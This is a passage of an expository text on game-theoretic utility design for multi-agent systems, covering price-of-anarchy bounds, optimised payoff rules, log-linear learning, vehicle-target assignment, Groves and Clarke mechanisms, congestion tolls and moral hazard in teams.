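It isn't obvious how to find the best $f$, because the designer has to consider every possible set of sites and options. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, reduce the problem to a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly. The argument goes as follows:

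1. Take any problem, its worst equilibrium and its best joint action. Delete all of the agents' other options. The ratio between the two values of $G$ stays the same, so we only need to consider problems where each agent has two options.
2. Describe each site by three numbers. At equilibrium, $k$ agents use it who wouldn't use it in the optimum. In the optimum, $l$ agents use it who don't at equilibrium. Another $x$ agents use it in both.
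3. Let $\theta(k,x,l)$ be the total value of all sites of that type. The equilibrium is worth $\sum w(k+x)\,\theta(k,x,l)$ and the optimum is worth $\sum w(l+x)\,\theta(k,x,l)$.
4. No agent gains by switching alone to its optimal option. Adding up these conditions over all agents gives
$$\sum \big[k f(k+x) - l f(k+x+1)\big]\,\theta(k,x,l) \ge 0.$$
5. Scale the values so that the equilibrium is worth 1, and choose the $\theta$ that make the optimum as large as possible. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by that maximum.

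Step 4 only requires the conditions to hold in total, so it might include problems where some agent would prefer to move. Paccagnan and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the answer, because there is always a problem with the same ratio in which no agent would prefer to move.

In the P, Q, R example, one agent uses P only at the poor equilibrium and another uses it only in the optimum. Q appears only in the optimum and R only at the equilibrium. With $f(1) = 1$, the sum in step 4 is $10[1 - f(2)] - 9 + 1 = 2 - 10f(2)$. Under the WLU, $f(2) = 0$ and the sum is 2, which satisfies the equilibrium requirement that it not be negative. With $f(2) = 0.418$ the sum is −2.18, so at least one agent would gain by moving.

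A second linear program finds the best $f$. It looks for the smallest number $\rho$ for which some choice of $f$ satisfies

$$w(l+x) - \rho\, w(k+x) + k f(k+x) - l f(k+x+1) \le 0$$

for every type of site. To see why this works, multiply each inequality by $\theta(k,x,l)$ and add them all up. The terms with $f$ are at least zero in total by step 4, so the optimum is worth at most $\rho$ times the equilibrium. For 20 agents, the program has 21 unknowns and 801 constraints, which is tiny, and its size doesn't depend on how many options each agent has.

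### Why the usual proof method is too loose

Researchers usually bound the price of anarchy with a smoothness argument, of which the half-of-optimum proof is an example. We look for numbers $\lambda$ and $\mu$ such that, for every pair of joint actions $a$ and $o$,

$$\sum_i g_i(o_i, a_{-i}) \ge \lambda\, G(o) - \mu\, G(a).$$

If $a$ is an equilibrium and the payoffs never add up to more than $G$, then $G(a)$ is at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ of the optimum. Our proof used $\lambda = \mu = 1$.

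Halving all the payoffs shows the weakness. The agents' choices and equilibria don't change, but $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are both halved, so the guarantee drops from 1/2 to 1/3. The argument treats the payoffs as if they added up to $G$, so it gives a poor bound when they add up to less. At crowded sites, the optimised payoffs add up to less than the site's value. For example, two agents at a site worth 10 receive only 8.36 between them.

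Paccagnan and colleagues show that among payoffs of this kind, equal sharing, the one design whose payoffs add up exactly to $G$, always has the best smoothness bound. For coverage, that bound is 1/2, so a designer who relied on smoothness bounds would reject payoffs that guarantee 63%.

### Where 63% comes from

For coverage, we can derive the best guarantee by hand. We write the price of anarchy as $1/(1+\chi)$, so a smaller $\chi$ is better, and set $f(1) = 1$. Poor equilibria come from two opposite problems.

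If $f(j)$ is too high, agents crowd together. Suppose $j$ agents are at a site worth 1, and $j-1$ of them could each cover a different empty site worth $f(j)$. None gains by moving, so $G$ stays at 1 when it could be $1 + (j-1)f(j)$. We therefore need $(j-1)f(j) \le \chi$.

If $f(2)$ is too low, agents won't move to a site that another agent ought to leave, as happened with P, Q and R. A longer version of that example has a row of sites worth $1, f(2), f(2)^2, \dots$, with one agent at each. The first agent could move to an empty site worth 1, and every other agent could move to the site before its own. Each move would leave the mover's payoff unchanged, so nobody has an incentive to move. In a very long row, the occupied sites are worth $1/(1-f(2))$ in total, and the group would gain another 1 if everyone moved. The ratio of the current total to the total after the moves is $1/(2 - f(2))$,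 so we need $1 - f(2) \le \chi$. A similar example with $j$ agents at each step gives the general condition $j f(j) - f(j+1) \le \chi$.

This condition means that $f(2)$ must be at least $1 - \chi$, $f(3)$ at least $2 - 3\chi$, and in general

$$f(j) \ge (j-1)!\left(1 - \chi \sum_{i=1}^{j-1} \frac{1}{i!}\right).$$

The sum approaches $e - 1 \approx 1.718$ as $j$ grows. If $\chi$ is less than $1/(e-1)$, the bracket stays above a positive constant, so the factorial makes $f(j)$ grow without bound and agents crowd together. The smallest workable value is therefore $\chi = 1/(e-1)$, which gives a price of anarchy of $1 - 1/e \approx 0.632$.

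| Agents at the site | WLU | Equal sharing | Best worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.418 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.254 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.180 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.139 |

In *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017) credit these payoffs to Martin Gairing, who published them in 2009. They prove that the two conditions give the exact price of anarchy when $f$ never increases with crowding. They also note that, unless P = NP, even a central planner can't guarantee more than $1 - 1/e$ in polynomial time on every coverage problem. Letting the agents decide for themselves therefore doesn't lower the worst-case guarantee, provided they reach an equilibrium.

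### A better worst case costs a worse best case

The optimised payoffs do badly when two agents choose between sites A and B, worth 10 and 4. An agent that shares A receives 4.18, more than the 4 it would get at B, so both agents go to A. This is the only equilibrium, and its value is 10 out of a possible 14. Under the WLU, the agents would have split up.

No choice of $f$ gives both a price of anarchy above 1/2 and a price of stability of 1. If the price of anarchy is above 1/2, then $\chi$ is below 1, so $f(2)$ must be positive. Suppose two agents choose between a site worth 1 and a site worth slightly less than $f(2)$. Both will choose the first site, so the best equilibrium is not optimal and the price of stability is below 1.

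Ramaswamy and colleagues calculate the exact trade-off for payoffs that never increase with crowding. For large groups, their formula gives:

| Guaranteed price of anarchy | Best possible price of stability |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.632 | 0.632 |

The WLU is the only design of this type with a price of stability of 1. It is a good choice if the agents' learning rule can steer them to the best equilibrium. If the designer can't control which equilibrium they reach, the optimised payoffs are safer.

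The trade-off arises because the agents know only the sites they can choose and how many agents are at each. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it disappears if each agent also learns, roughly, the value of the best uncovered site that the group could reach through a chain of moves. The agent uses the optimised payoffs if that value is higher than the value of the best site it can choose that no other agent covers, and the WLU otherwise.

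This rule solves both examples. When agent 1 is at P and agent 2 is at R, agent 2 learns that Q, worth 9, would become available if it took over P. It therefore uses the optimised payoffs and moves to P, and agent 1 then moves to Q. At A and B, no chain of moves leads to a better site, so the agents use the WLU and stay apart. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that every equilibrium under this rule is worth at least $1 - 1/e$ of the optimum, and that at least one equilibrium is optimal. The type of information matters more than the amount, since the team payoff depends on the whole group's actions and its price of anarchy for coverage is still only 1/2.

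### When returns diminish slowly

Coverage is an extreme case, because a second agent adds nothing at all. If later agents still add something, the guarantees improve. The curvature $c$ measures how much returns diminish by the time all $n$ agents are at one site:

$$c = 1 - \frac{w(n) - w(n-1)}{w(1)}.$$

Vetta showed that if $G$ is monotone and submodular, every equilibrium of a valid system is worth at least $1/(1+c)$ of the optimum. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021), in *Tractable Mechanisms for Computing Near-Optimal Utility Functions*, construct payoffs that raise this guarantee to $1 - c/e$ when $G$ is a sum over sites. This matches the guarantee of the best fast centralised algorithms.

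| What the last agent adds, compared with the first | Curvature | Guarantee for valid payoffs | Guarantee for optimised payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Half as much | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 90% as much | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| The same | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These are worst cases, so typical results may be much better. In a companion paper with the same title as the work on linear programs, Paccagnan and Marden (2018) tested three designs on 100,000 random problems. In each problem, ten vehicles chose among eleven targets, and each vehicle had two options and an 80% chance of success. These are the values of the worst equilibrium as a fraction of the optimum:

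| Payoff | Theoretical guarantee | Worst result in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| WLU | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| Equal sharing | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Optimised | 0.688 | 0.802 |

For any threshold up to 95% of the optimum, the optimised payoffs also left fewer problems with an equilibrium below it than either of the other two designs. But this comparison uses only the worst equilibrium of each problem, which is the measure that favours the optimised payoffs, so it does not capture the WLU's advantage on problems where its best equilibrium is better.

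Paccagnan and Marden also simulated 100 wireless stations, each storing five data items from a catalogue of 1,000, and compared the optimised payoffs with equal sharing. The stations reached an equilibrium within 11 rounds of taking turns, and the optimised payoffs satisfied more requests on average as well as in the worst case. Paccagnan and Marden didn't test the WLU on this problem.

*Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) studies congestion problems, where the designer wants to minimise a cost. With 20 agents, and with each resource's total cost growing with the square of its number of users, the worst-case ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost was 49% higher with marginal-contribution payoffs than with optimised ones, and 24% higher with equal sharing. So although the WLU succeeded in the routing experiments, it doesn't necessarily have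 the best worst case for congestion.

### Increasing returns

If each new agent at a site adds at least as much as the one before, the objective is supermodular, and guarantees can be very weak. Suppose $n$ agents each have a private site worth 1, and all of them could also meet at a common site worth 1, where together they would produce $w(n)$. If everyone is at a private site, an agent that moves to the common site is alone there and still receives $f(1)$, so nobody has a reason to move, whatever $f$ the designer chose. This equilibrium is worth $n$ and the optimum is worth $w(n)$, so no design of this type can guarantee more than $n/w(n)$ of the optimum. If $w(j) = j^2$, that limit is 5% for 20 agents.

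A simple payoff achieves this bound. Each agent receives the full value $v$ of every site it chooses, however many others choose it too. Each agent then picks the option with the highest total value. The equilibrium is worth at least the sum of these totals across agents, because returns never diminish. The optimum is worth at most $w(n)/n$ times that sum, because a site produces the most per agent when all $n$ agents choose it.

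Equal sharing also achieves the bound, but the WLU doesn't. With two agents and $w(j) = j^2$, the WLU gives each agent 3 at a shared site worth 1. Neither gains by moving alone to a site worth 3, because the payoff there is also 3. Together they produce 4, but they would produce 12 if both moved. Rewarding agents for their marginal contribution keeps them in whatever joint work they already do, even if a much better joint project is available. Paccagnan and Marden's general formula gives the WLU a price of anarchy of $1/(2n-1)$ for this $w$, or about 2.6% for 20 agents.

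### When agents can't see each other

All the guarantees for optimised payoffs so far assume that an agent knows how many others are at each site it can choose. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) extends the linear program to cases where each agent can observe only some of the others. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) uses the same approach to calculate how much the guarantees weaken when agents lose information.

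For coverage, a single missing link lowers the best possible guarantee from 63% to at most 50%. Suppose agent 2 can only cover a site worth 1, and agent 1 can cover either that site or an empty one also worth 1. If agent 1 can't see agent 2, both sites look the same to it, so it has no reason to avoid the occupied one. The pair may cover a total value of 1 when 2 is possible, and no choice of payoffs can prevent this.

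Singh and Brown prove that if at least one agent in every pair can see the other, marginal-contribution payoffs guarantee exactly 1/2, however many links are missing in the other direction. So once any link is missing in such a network, no other design has a better worst case than the WLU. Agents that can see nobody else can lower the guarantee further. If $m$ agents are blind and the others can see everyone, the best possible guarantee is $1/(1+m)$, or $1/n$ if all $n$ agents are blind, and marginal-contribution payoffs achieve it. With four blind agents in a group of ten, the guarantee is 20%.

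For supermodular objectives, link failures do not lower the best possible guarantee, $n/w(n)$, because the simple payoff that ignores the other agents achieves it on any network. For objectives between these extremes, Singh and Brown rely on numerical results. With $w(j) = j^{0.75}$, the guarantee stays above one half even if every agent is blind. Payoffs optimised for full information also remain close to the best possible after some agents go blind, so a designer may not need to plan for each failure in advance.

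These bounds apply only when a pure equilibrium exists. One always exists if each agent sees either no other agent or every other agent except those that are completely cut off. On other networks there may be no pure equilibrium, and the price of anarchy then doesn't indicate how well the agents will do.

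## Learning rules that lead agents to the best equilibrium

If payoffs create several equilibria, the way agents revise their choices decides which one they reach. In the example with sites P, Q and R, the WLU has two equilibria, one worth 19 and the other 11. Suppose both agents start at P. If agent 1 moves first, it goes to Q and the pair reaches the best arrangement, but if agent 2 moves first, it goes to R and the pair is stuck at 11.

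Either way, the agents stop at an equilibrium, as they always do in a finite potential game if they take turns and move only to raise their own payoffs. But this process doesn't favour good equilibria over bad ones.

### Moving at the same time

Agents that always move simultaneously may never stop switching. Under any difference utility, two such agents who start at site A both switch to B, then both switch back, so $G$ alternates between 10 and 4 and never reaches 14.

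The usual remedy is inertia, meaning that an agent with a better option still stays put with some probability. If that probability is one half, there is a 50% chance each round that exactly one of the two agents moves. They therefore split up after two rounds on average, and then neither can gain by moving again.

Marden (2007), in *Learning in Large-Scale Games and Cooperative Control*, explains that agents with inertia also reach an equilibrium in weakly acyclic games, a broader class than potential games. In these games, some sequence of single-agent improvements leads from any joint action to an equilibrium, even if other sequences cycle. In each round, there is some chance that the next agent in such a sequence moves while the others keep their current actions, so the agents have a fixed positive chance of following the whole sequence. If they fail, they can try again from wherever they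 are, so the chance that they never reach an equilibrium is zero.

These agents still need to work out what payoffs their other actions would bring. *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games* (Marden, Young and colleagues, 2009) studies agents who choose simultaneously and learn only from the payoffs they receive. Marden's thesis tests a rule of this kind on a version of Braess' paradox with 1,000 drivers, who each experiment with another route about once in 400 rounds. Without tolls, the drivers approached the equilibrium in which everyone takes the shortcut, with a total delay of 2,000. Marden then added tolls equal to the extra delay each driver causes the others, which makes a driver's total cost the same as under the WLU. The total delay fell to about 1,500, the lowest possible.

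Noise makes this kind of learning much slower. In the version without tolls, when Marden added random errors to the delays that drivers observed, he used a rule under which drivers collect observations over phases of 500,000 rounds before changing their routes.

### Log-linear learning

Inertia can't rescue agents from a poor equilibrium. At P and R, any move by one agent lowers both its own payoff and $G$, so the pair can reach 19 only if someone accepts a temporary loss. Log-linear learning, which the economist Lawrence Blume introduced in 1993, makes agents do this occasionally. In each round, one agent, picked at random, revises its choice while the others stay put. It chooses action $a$ with probability

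$$\Pr(a) = \frac{\exp\big(g_i(a, z_{-i})/T\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(g_i(a', z_{-i})/T\big)}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how often the agent chooses something other than its best response. At a very high temperature it chooses almost at random, and as $T$ approaches zero it almost always picks a best response. With $T = 2$, agent 1 leaves P, where its payoff is 10, for Q, where its payoff is 9, in about 38% of its turns. If agent 2 has the next turn, it moves from R to P with probability about 99%.

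The agents in the bar experiments used the same exponential formula, but applied it to estimates from past weeks. Here the agent knows the exact payoff of each action, given the others' present choices. With exact payoffs, subtracting $D_i(z_{-i})$ multiplies the formula's numerator and denominator by the same number, so all difference utilities, including the team payoff, the WLU and the AU, produce identical behaviour. The WLU's better learnability therefore no longer matters, though the WLU may still be easier to compute from local information.

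### Where the agents spend their time

With difference utilities, the share of time that the agents spend at each joint action approaches

$$\pi(z) = \frac{\exp\big(G(z)/T\big)}{\sum_{y} \exp\big(G(y)/T\big)}.$$

To prove this, we compare how often the agents move between two joint actions in each direction:

1. Let $z$ and $z'$ differ only in agent $i$'s action. The agents move from $z$ to $z'$ with probability $\frac{1}{n}\exp(g_i(z')/T)/S$, where $S$ is the sum in the denominator of the learning rule. The reverse move has the same $S$, because the other agents' actions are the same.
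2. Dividing one probability by the other gives
$$\frac{\Pr(z \to z')}{\Pr(z' \to z)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{g_i(z') - g_i(z)}{T}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{G(z') - G(z)}{T}\right).$$
The second equality holds because a difference utility gives the agent the same gain as $G$.
3. This ratio equals $\pi(z')/\pi(z)$, so $\pi(z)\Pr(z \to z') = \pi(z')\Pr(z' \to z)$. This condition is called detailed balance. If two or more agents' actions differ, both sides are zero, since only one agent moves per round.
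4. The flows in and out of each joint action therefore cancel, and a system that starts with the distribution $\pi$ keeps it. The agents can get from any joint action to any other, and can also stay where they are, so $\pi$ is the only such distribution and they approach it from any starting point.

For P, Q and R at $T = 2$, this gives:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | $G$ | $\exp(G/2)$, as a fraction of the largest | Share of time |
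|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | 10 | 0.011 | 1.1% |
| P | R | 11 | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| Q | P | 19 | 1 | 96.1% |
| Q | R | 10 | 0.011 | 1.1% |

The agents spend 96% of their time at the optimum. They spend hardly more time at the poor equilibrium than at the two joint actions that aren't equilibria, because only the value of $G$ matters in the long run. Lowering the temperature brings the share of time spent at the optimum as close to 100% as the designer likes.

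### What the guarantee needs

*From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log-Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists three standard assumptions: the payoffs form a potential game, agents revise one at a time, and an agent can switch to any of its actions.

For our purposes the potential must also be exact and equal to $G$, because the agents move toward high potential even where $G$ is low. Equal sharing at sites A and B has an exact potential of 15 when both agents are at A and 14 when they split up. At a low temperature, agents with these payoffs would therefore spend most of their time together at A, where $G$ is 10, although splitting up would raise it to 14.

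Factored payoffs aren't enough either, because log-linear learning responds to the size of a gain as well as its direction. In the heavy table example, $G$ is 3 if both people leave the table, 0 if only one lifts and 5 if they carry it together. Suppose each person receives 3 for leaving it and 0 for lifting if the other leaves it, but 0 for leaving it and 1 for lifting if the other lifts. These payoffs are factored, yet a person loses only 1 by giving up on the carry but 3 by starting to lift alone, so at low temperatures both people nearly always leave the table where it is.

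Having the agents revise one at a time matters just as much. Suppose the agents at A and B have the WLU but both revise in every round. Each agent's new site then depends only on where the other one was. At a low temperature, they spend a quarter of their time in the long run at each of the four joint actions, so the average value of $G$ is 10.5.

An agent that can't switch freely among its actions can also upset the result. In the following example, both agents have the team payoff. Agent 1 sets a switch, and agent 2 moves along a row, one step at a time:

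| Switch | Agent 2 on the left | In the middle | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Down | 10 | −10 | −10 |

To get from the state worth 9 to the optimum, worth 10, agent 2 must lose 9 by stepping to the middle and then step left, although stepping back to the right would gain 9. At low temperatures each step has probability roughly $e^{-9/T}$, so both together have probability about $e^{-18/T}$. Leaving the optimum requires only one loss of 10, when agent 1 flips the switch, after which agent 2 can move right without further loss. The agents therefore spend nearly all their time in the state worth 9.

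In Marden's solution, the agent picks one reachable action at random and compares only that action with its present one. From the middle, agent 2 sometimes considers only the left, which is no worse than staying. Marden proves that this restores the distribution proportional to $\exp(G/T)$, provided that agents can reverse every move, can reach every action through some chain of moves, and are as likely to consider a move as its reverse.

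He tried this rule on four agents who had to meet on a 10-by-10 grid with an obstacle. Each agent could move only to a neighbouring square. Its payoff, the WLU, was minus the total distance to the agents it was linked to. In the run he shows, the temperature fell steadily and all four agents met.

Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, require only that the agents spend almost all their time at maxima of the potential when the temperature is low. They show that modified rules can keep this weaker guarantee when several agents revise at once, when the available actions change, or when agents observe only the payoffs they receive. The exact formula for the long-run distribution then usually no longer holds, but a designer who only wants the optimum doesn't need it.

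Actions with later effects are harder to deal with because their value depends on how the agents will behave later, which changes as they learn (*Episodic Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams*, 2022). The paper's method combines log-linear learning with value iteration, a standard way to calculate the long-term value of each state.

### Why it can take so long

A low temperature keeps agents at the optimum once they have found it, but it also keeps them at poor equilibria. For the P, Q and R example, we can calculate both effects exactly. The last column gives the average number of rounds that the agents need to reach the optimum from the equilibrium worth 11:

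| Temperature | Long-run share of time at the optimum | Rounds to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 6 |
| 2 | 96% | 6 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 8 |
| 0.5 | More than 99.99% | 18 |
| 0.2 | More than 99.99% | 300 |
| 0.1 | More than 99.99% | 44,000 |

Here an agent has to accept a loss of only 1 to escape, and a temperature of 1 or 2 works very well. If escaping required a loss of 5, the waiting time at low temperatures would grow like $e^{5/T}$ instead of $e^{1/T}$.

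In a large group, a moderate temperature may not be low enough. A hundred agents with ten options each have $10^{100}$ joint actions, and they can spend nearly all their time on mediocre ones even if each of those is unlikely. If the best joint action beats all the others by exactly 1, the temperature has to be about 1/230 before the agents play it half the time, since $\ln(10^{100})$ is about 230. At that temperature, an agent choosing between its present action and one with a payoff 1 lower would pick the worse one about once in $10^{100}$ turns.

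Borowski and Marden (2015), in *Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games*, note that the worst-case convergence time is exponential in the number of agents. They modify the rule so that this time grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents, even if agents join and leave. Their result applies when the agents fall into a limited number of populations and payoffs depend only on how many members of each population choose each action. *Finite-time convergence to an $\epsilon$-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) bounds the convergence time for potential games in general, whereas earlier work had shown only that agents converge eventually.

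Designers can also start with a high temperature and lower it gradually, as Marden did on the grid. The agents then explore widely at first and settle down later, but they can still get stuck if the temperature falls too quickly.

### Assigning vehicles to targets

Gürdal Arslan, Jason Marden and Jeff Shamma combined the WLU with learning rules of this kind in a 2007 study of autonomous vehicles that choose their own targets. Each vehicle has some probability of destroying each target, and $G$ is the total expected value of the targets destroyed. If $V_j$ is the value of target $j$ and $p_{ij}$ is vehicle $i$'s chance of destroying it, then

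$$G(z) = \sum_j V_j\Big[1 - \prod_{i:\, z_i = j}(1 - p_{ij})\Big].$$

A vehicle's WLU is the value of its target, times its own chance of success, times the probability that all the other vehicles that chose that target fail. For example, a vehicle with an 80% chance of destroying a target worth 10 receives 8 if it is alone. If another vehicle with the same chance joins it, each receives 1.6. To compute this payoff, a vehicle only needs to know about the others that have chosen the same target.

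The vehicles negotiate before they act, repeatedly proposing targets and revising their proposals. Log-linear learning suits this process well because a bad proposal only prolongs the negotiation, whereas a router that experiments with a bad path delays real traffic.

Arslan and colleagues developed two negotiation rules and proved that both converge. One is a selective version of log-linear learning, in which a vehicle considers only some of its targets at each turn. In the other, each vehicle tracks how much better it would have done with other targets, gives more weight to recent rounds, and sometimes keeps its current target (inertia). In their simulations, the negotiations consistently led to near-optimal assignments if the vehicles had suitable payoffs. The objective has diminishing returns, so even the worst equilibrium under the WLU is worth at least half the optimum. The simulated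 assignments were much better than that guarantee, but they don't show how much the learning rules contributed, because most equilibria of these problems may already have been good.

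## Budget balance: payoffs that must add up to the value produced

Budget balance requires the agents' payoffs to add up exactly to the value produced, whatever the agents do. This matters when the agents are people or firms, who usually want real money, because someone then has to cover any shortfall and keep any surplus. It doesn't matter for vehicles that negotiate over targets, because their payoffs exist only as numbers in their software.

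Under the WLU, agents' payoffs can add up to less than the value produced, as at a crowded site, or to more, as on a joint project. Gopalakrishnan notes that many applications don't need balanced payoffs.

People also have preferences that the designer didn't choose and may not know, and they bear costs that the designer can't observe. The designer then has to motivate honest reports or hard work as well, and both aims can conflict with budget balance.

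### Paying for honest reports

Suppose a planner has to choose an outcome $a$, which would give each agent $i$ a benefit $v_i(a)$ that only that agent knows. The global objective is the total benefit, $G(a) = \sum_j v_j(a)$. The planner asks each agent to report its benefits, then picks the outcome $a^*$ with the highest reported total. The reports $\hat v_j$ may be false.

In the scheme that the economist Theodore Groves devised, the planner charges agent $i$

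$$t_i = h_i(\hat v_{-i}) - \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(a^*),$$

where $h_i$ can be any function of the other agents' reports. Bachrach and Rosenschein (2008), in *Distributed Multiagent Resource Allocation in Diminishing Marginal Return Domains*, use this formula and note that it makes honest reporting the rational choice. The reason is simple:

1. After the charge, agent $i$ is left with $v_i(a^*) + \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(a^*) - h_i(\hat v_{-i})$.
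2. The agent can't influence the last term, so it wants the outcome that maximises its true benefit plus everyone else's reported benefits.
3. If the agent reports honestly, the planner picks exactly that outcome. No lie can do better, whatever the others report.

The agent's action is now its report. When the other agents report honestly, the agent's net payoff is $G$ minus a term it can't affect, so this payoff is a difference utility.

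Edward Clarke's version sets $h_i$ to the highest total that the other agents could have reached without agent $i$. The agent's net payoff is then its marginal contribution, the best total with the agent minus the best total without it. The WLU differs slightly because it holds the other agents' actions fixed, while Clarke's planner chooses a new outcome for them after removing the agent.

Two bidders value a single item at 10 and 7. The first bidder wins. Without that bidder, the second would have had a benefit of 7, so the winner pays 7 and is left with a net benefit of 3. The loser pays nothing, because its presence doesn't change what the winner gets.

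The winner can't lower the price by claiming a value of 8, because the price depends only on the other bid. If it claimed 6, it would lose the item and the gain of 3. If the losing bidder claimed 11, it would win but pay 10 for something worth 7 to it.

### Where the money goes

The two bidders keep 3 of the 10 that the item is worth, and the other 7 must go to someone else. If the planner gave the 7 to the loser, the loser would receive the amount of its own bid, so it would bid just under 10 to get more. Giving the loser even half of its bid would tempt it to exaggerate.

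An outside seller can keep the 7 only if the seller doesn't have to report a private value. Suppose the seller values the item at 4 and the only buyer values it at 10. The trade creates a gain of 6 and requires both of them, so each has a marginal contribution of 6. Under Clarke's rule the buyer pays 4 and the seller receives 10, so the planner has to supply the other 6.

Bachrach and Rosenschein object that schemes of this kind may leave money with the planner, and that the agents may have no central authority they all trust. They propose a market instead, in which each resource has an owner who offers agents a wage for using it and keeps the rest of what they produce. In each round, every agent asks one randomly chosen owner for an offer and moves if the offer beats its present wage. Everything produced goes to an agent or an owner, so the payments balance. Bachrach and Rosenschein prove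 that the allocation converges to the optimum if returns diminish and competition among the owners is strong. The expected time to converge grows in proportion to $k \ln n$ for $k$ resources and $n$ agents.

### Tolls

A marginal-cost toll applies the same idea to congestion. If $x$ drivers use a road and each has a delay of $\ell(x)$, the last driver adds this much to the total delay:

$$x\,\ell(x) - (x-1)\,\ell(x-1) = \ell(x) + (x-1)\big[\ell(x) - \ell(x-1)\big].$$

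The first term on the right is the delay the driver already experiences. The second is the extra delay the driver causes others, which the toll charges for. The driver's own delay and the toll together equal the driver's marginal contribution to total delay.

We can check this on the Hex network, with three of the six drivers on each road. The toll is 20 on a narrow stretch (delay $10x$) and 2 on a long one (delay $50 + x$), so each driver's delay of 83 and tolls of 22 add up to a total cost of 105. A driver who switched to the link would have a delay of 81 but pay tolls of 20 and 30 on the two narrow stretches, for a total of 131, so no driver gains by switching. The WLU gave the same costs.

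The tolls raise 132 in total. If the planner keeps the money, each driver's cost is 105, compared with 92 when there are no tolls and the link is congested. The drivers are better off only if they get the money back. An equal refund of 22 each lowers the cost to 83, but it slightly weakens the incentive to stay off the link. A driver who took the link would raise total revenue to 188 and get back a sixth of the extra 56. That isn't enough to make switching worthwhile here, because switching costs an extra 26, and the share returned would be even smaller with thousands of drivers.

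The planner in this example needs no reports from drivers, since it can count cars and every driver's time has the same value. If one vehicle is an ambulance, the toll for delaying it should be higher, so the planner has to know who is in a hurry. Every driver would like to claim to be in a hurry, because the claim raises other people's tolls and clears the road. Drivers therefore need an incentive to report honestly, which Groves' charges provide.

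A driver deciding whether a road is worth the toll already takes their own hurry into account. Private values like this cause a problem only if the designer's objective includes them too. Gopalakrishnan (2013) makes this distinction for sharing rules in general in *Characterizing distribution rules for cost sharing games*.

### Teams that share exactly what they produce

A planner may know everyone's preferences but be unable to see how hard anyone works. Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) studies this problem in a team whose total output is visible. In a team of two partners, for example, output might be $x = a_1 + a_2$, where partner $i$'s effort $a_i$ costs that partner $a_i^2/2$. The surplus, which is output minus both partners' costs, reaches its maximum of 1 when each partner's effort is 1.

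If the partners split the output equally, each receives only half of what an extra unit of effort produces. Each therefore chooses an effort of 1/2, and the surplus falls to 0.75. With ten partners, each chooses an effort of 1/10, and the surplus is 0.95 out of a possible 5.

No rule that divides the whole output among two or more members can make the efficient effort an equilibrium. Let $s_i(x)$ be member $i$'s share when the output is $x$, with the shares always adding up to $x$. For the efficient effort to be an equilibrium, each member must gain a full unit of pay for each extra unit of output, so $s_i'(x) = 1$ for every $i$. But because the shares add up to $x$, their slopes must add up to 1, so they can't all equal 1 when there is more than one member.

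This argument covers only smooth sharing rules, and a rule might use sudden jumps in pay. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, fills in a proof that covers them all:

1. Suppose the efficient efforts are an equilibrium, with output $x^*$. Pick a small amount $\varepsilon$. Each member could slack just enough to lower output to $x^* - \varepsilon$.
2. The output doesn't reveal who slacked. So when output drops by $\varepsilon$, every member's pay must fall by at least the effort cost that this member would have saved by slacking.
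3. Total pay falls by exactly $\varepsilon$, because the shares add up to the output. So the savings of all $n$ members must add up to no more than $\varepsilon$.
4. At the efficient efforts, a small cut saves a member almost exactly what it costs in output. Otherwise a different effort would give a higher surplus. Each saving is therefore about $\varepsilon$, and together they come to about $n\varepsilon$, which is too much.

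When $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each of the two partners would save 0.00995 by slacking. Deterring both requires pay cuts totaling 0.0199, but the lost output is only 0.01.

Dividing $G$ equally among the agents was both balanced and factored in the two-site example because choosing a site had no private cost. This result differs because the objective includes private costs, and each member bears its own in full but receives only a fraction of the output.

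### Breaking the budget

A difference utility makes the partners work efficiently. If each receives $x - 1$, each gains a full unit of pay per unit of output and chooses an effort of 1. Output is then 2, each partner gets 1, and the budget balances, but only at this output. If output falls to 1.9, the partners receive 1.8 between them, and the remaining 0.1 has to go to someone else. If output rises to 2.1, they receive 2.2, and someone else has to add 0.1.

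Border describes a scheme that never needs outside money. Each partner receives a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing otherwise. With bonuses of 0.9, a partner who works fully when the other does gains 0.4 after the cost of effort, while slacking gains nothing. But both partners doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because if one is idle, the other would have to put in an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to earn the 0.9 bonus.

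Partners who fall slightly short will also be tempted to ignore the rule and divide the output anyway. Holmstrom therefore argues that a firm needs a principal, an outsider who runs a pay scheme that does not balance. This gives firms with separate owners an advantage over partnerships. However, under the bonus scheme, the owner would gain by paying one partner to slack, because the owner keeps 1.9 when output is 1.9 but only 0.2 when output is 2.

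The theorem assumes that pay depends only on total output. *How to share it out* (2017) shows that a team can reach efficient effort and still share out everything it produces if pay can also depend on other evidence of effort, such as a sufficiently precise ranking of the members.

Members' attitudes to risk also matter. Rasmusen (1987) studies teams whose members are not risk-neutral. A team can threaten to fine one member at random whenever output falls short and divide the fine among the rest. The money stays in the team, so the threat doesn't affect members who care only about expected pay, but it may frighten those who dislike risk.

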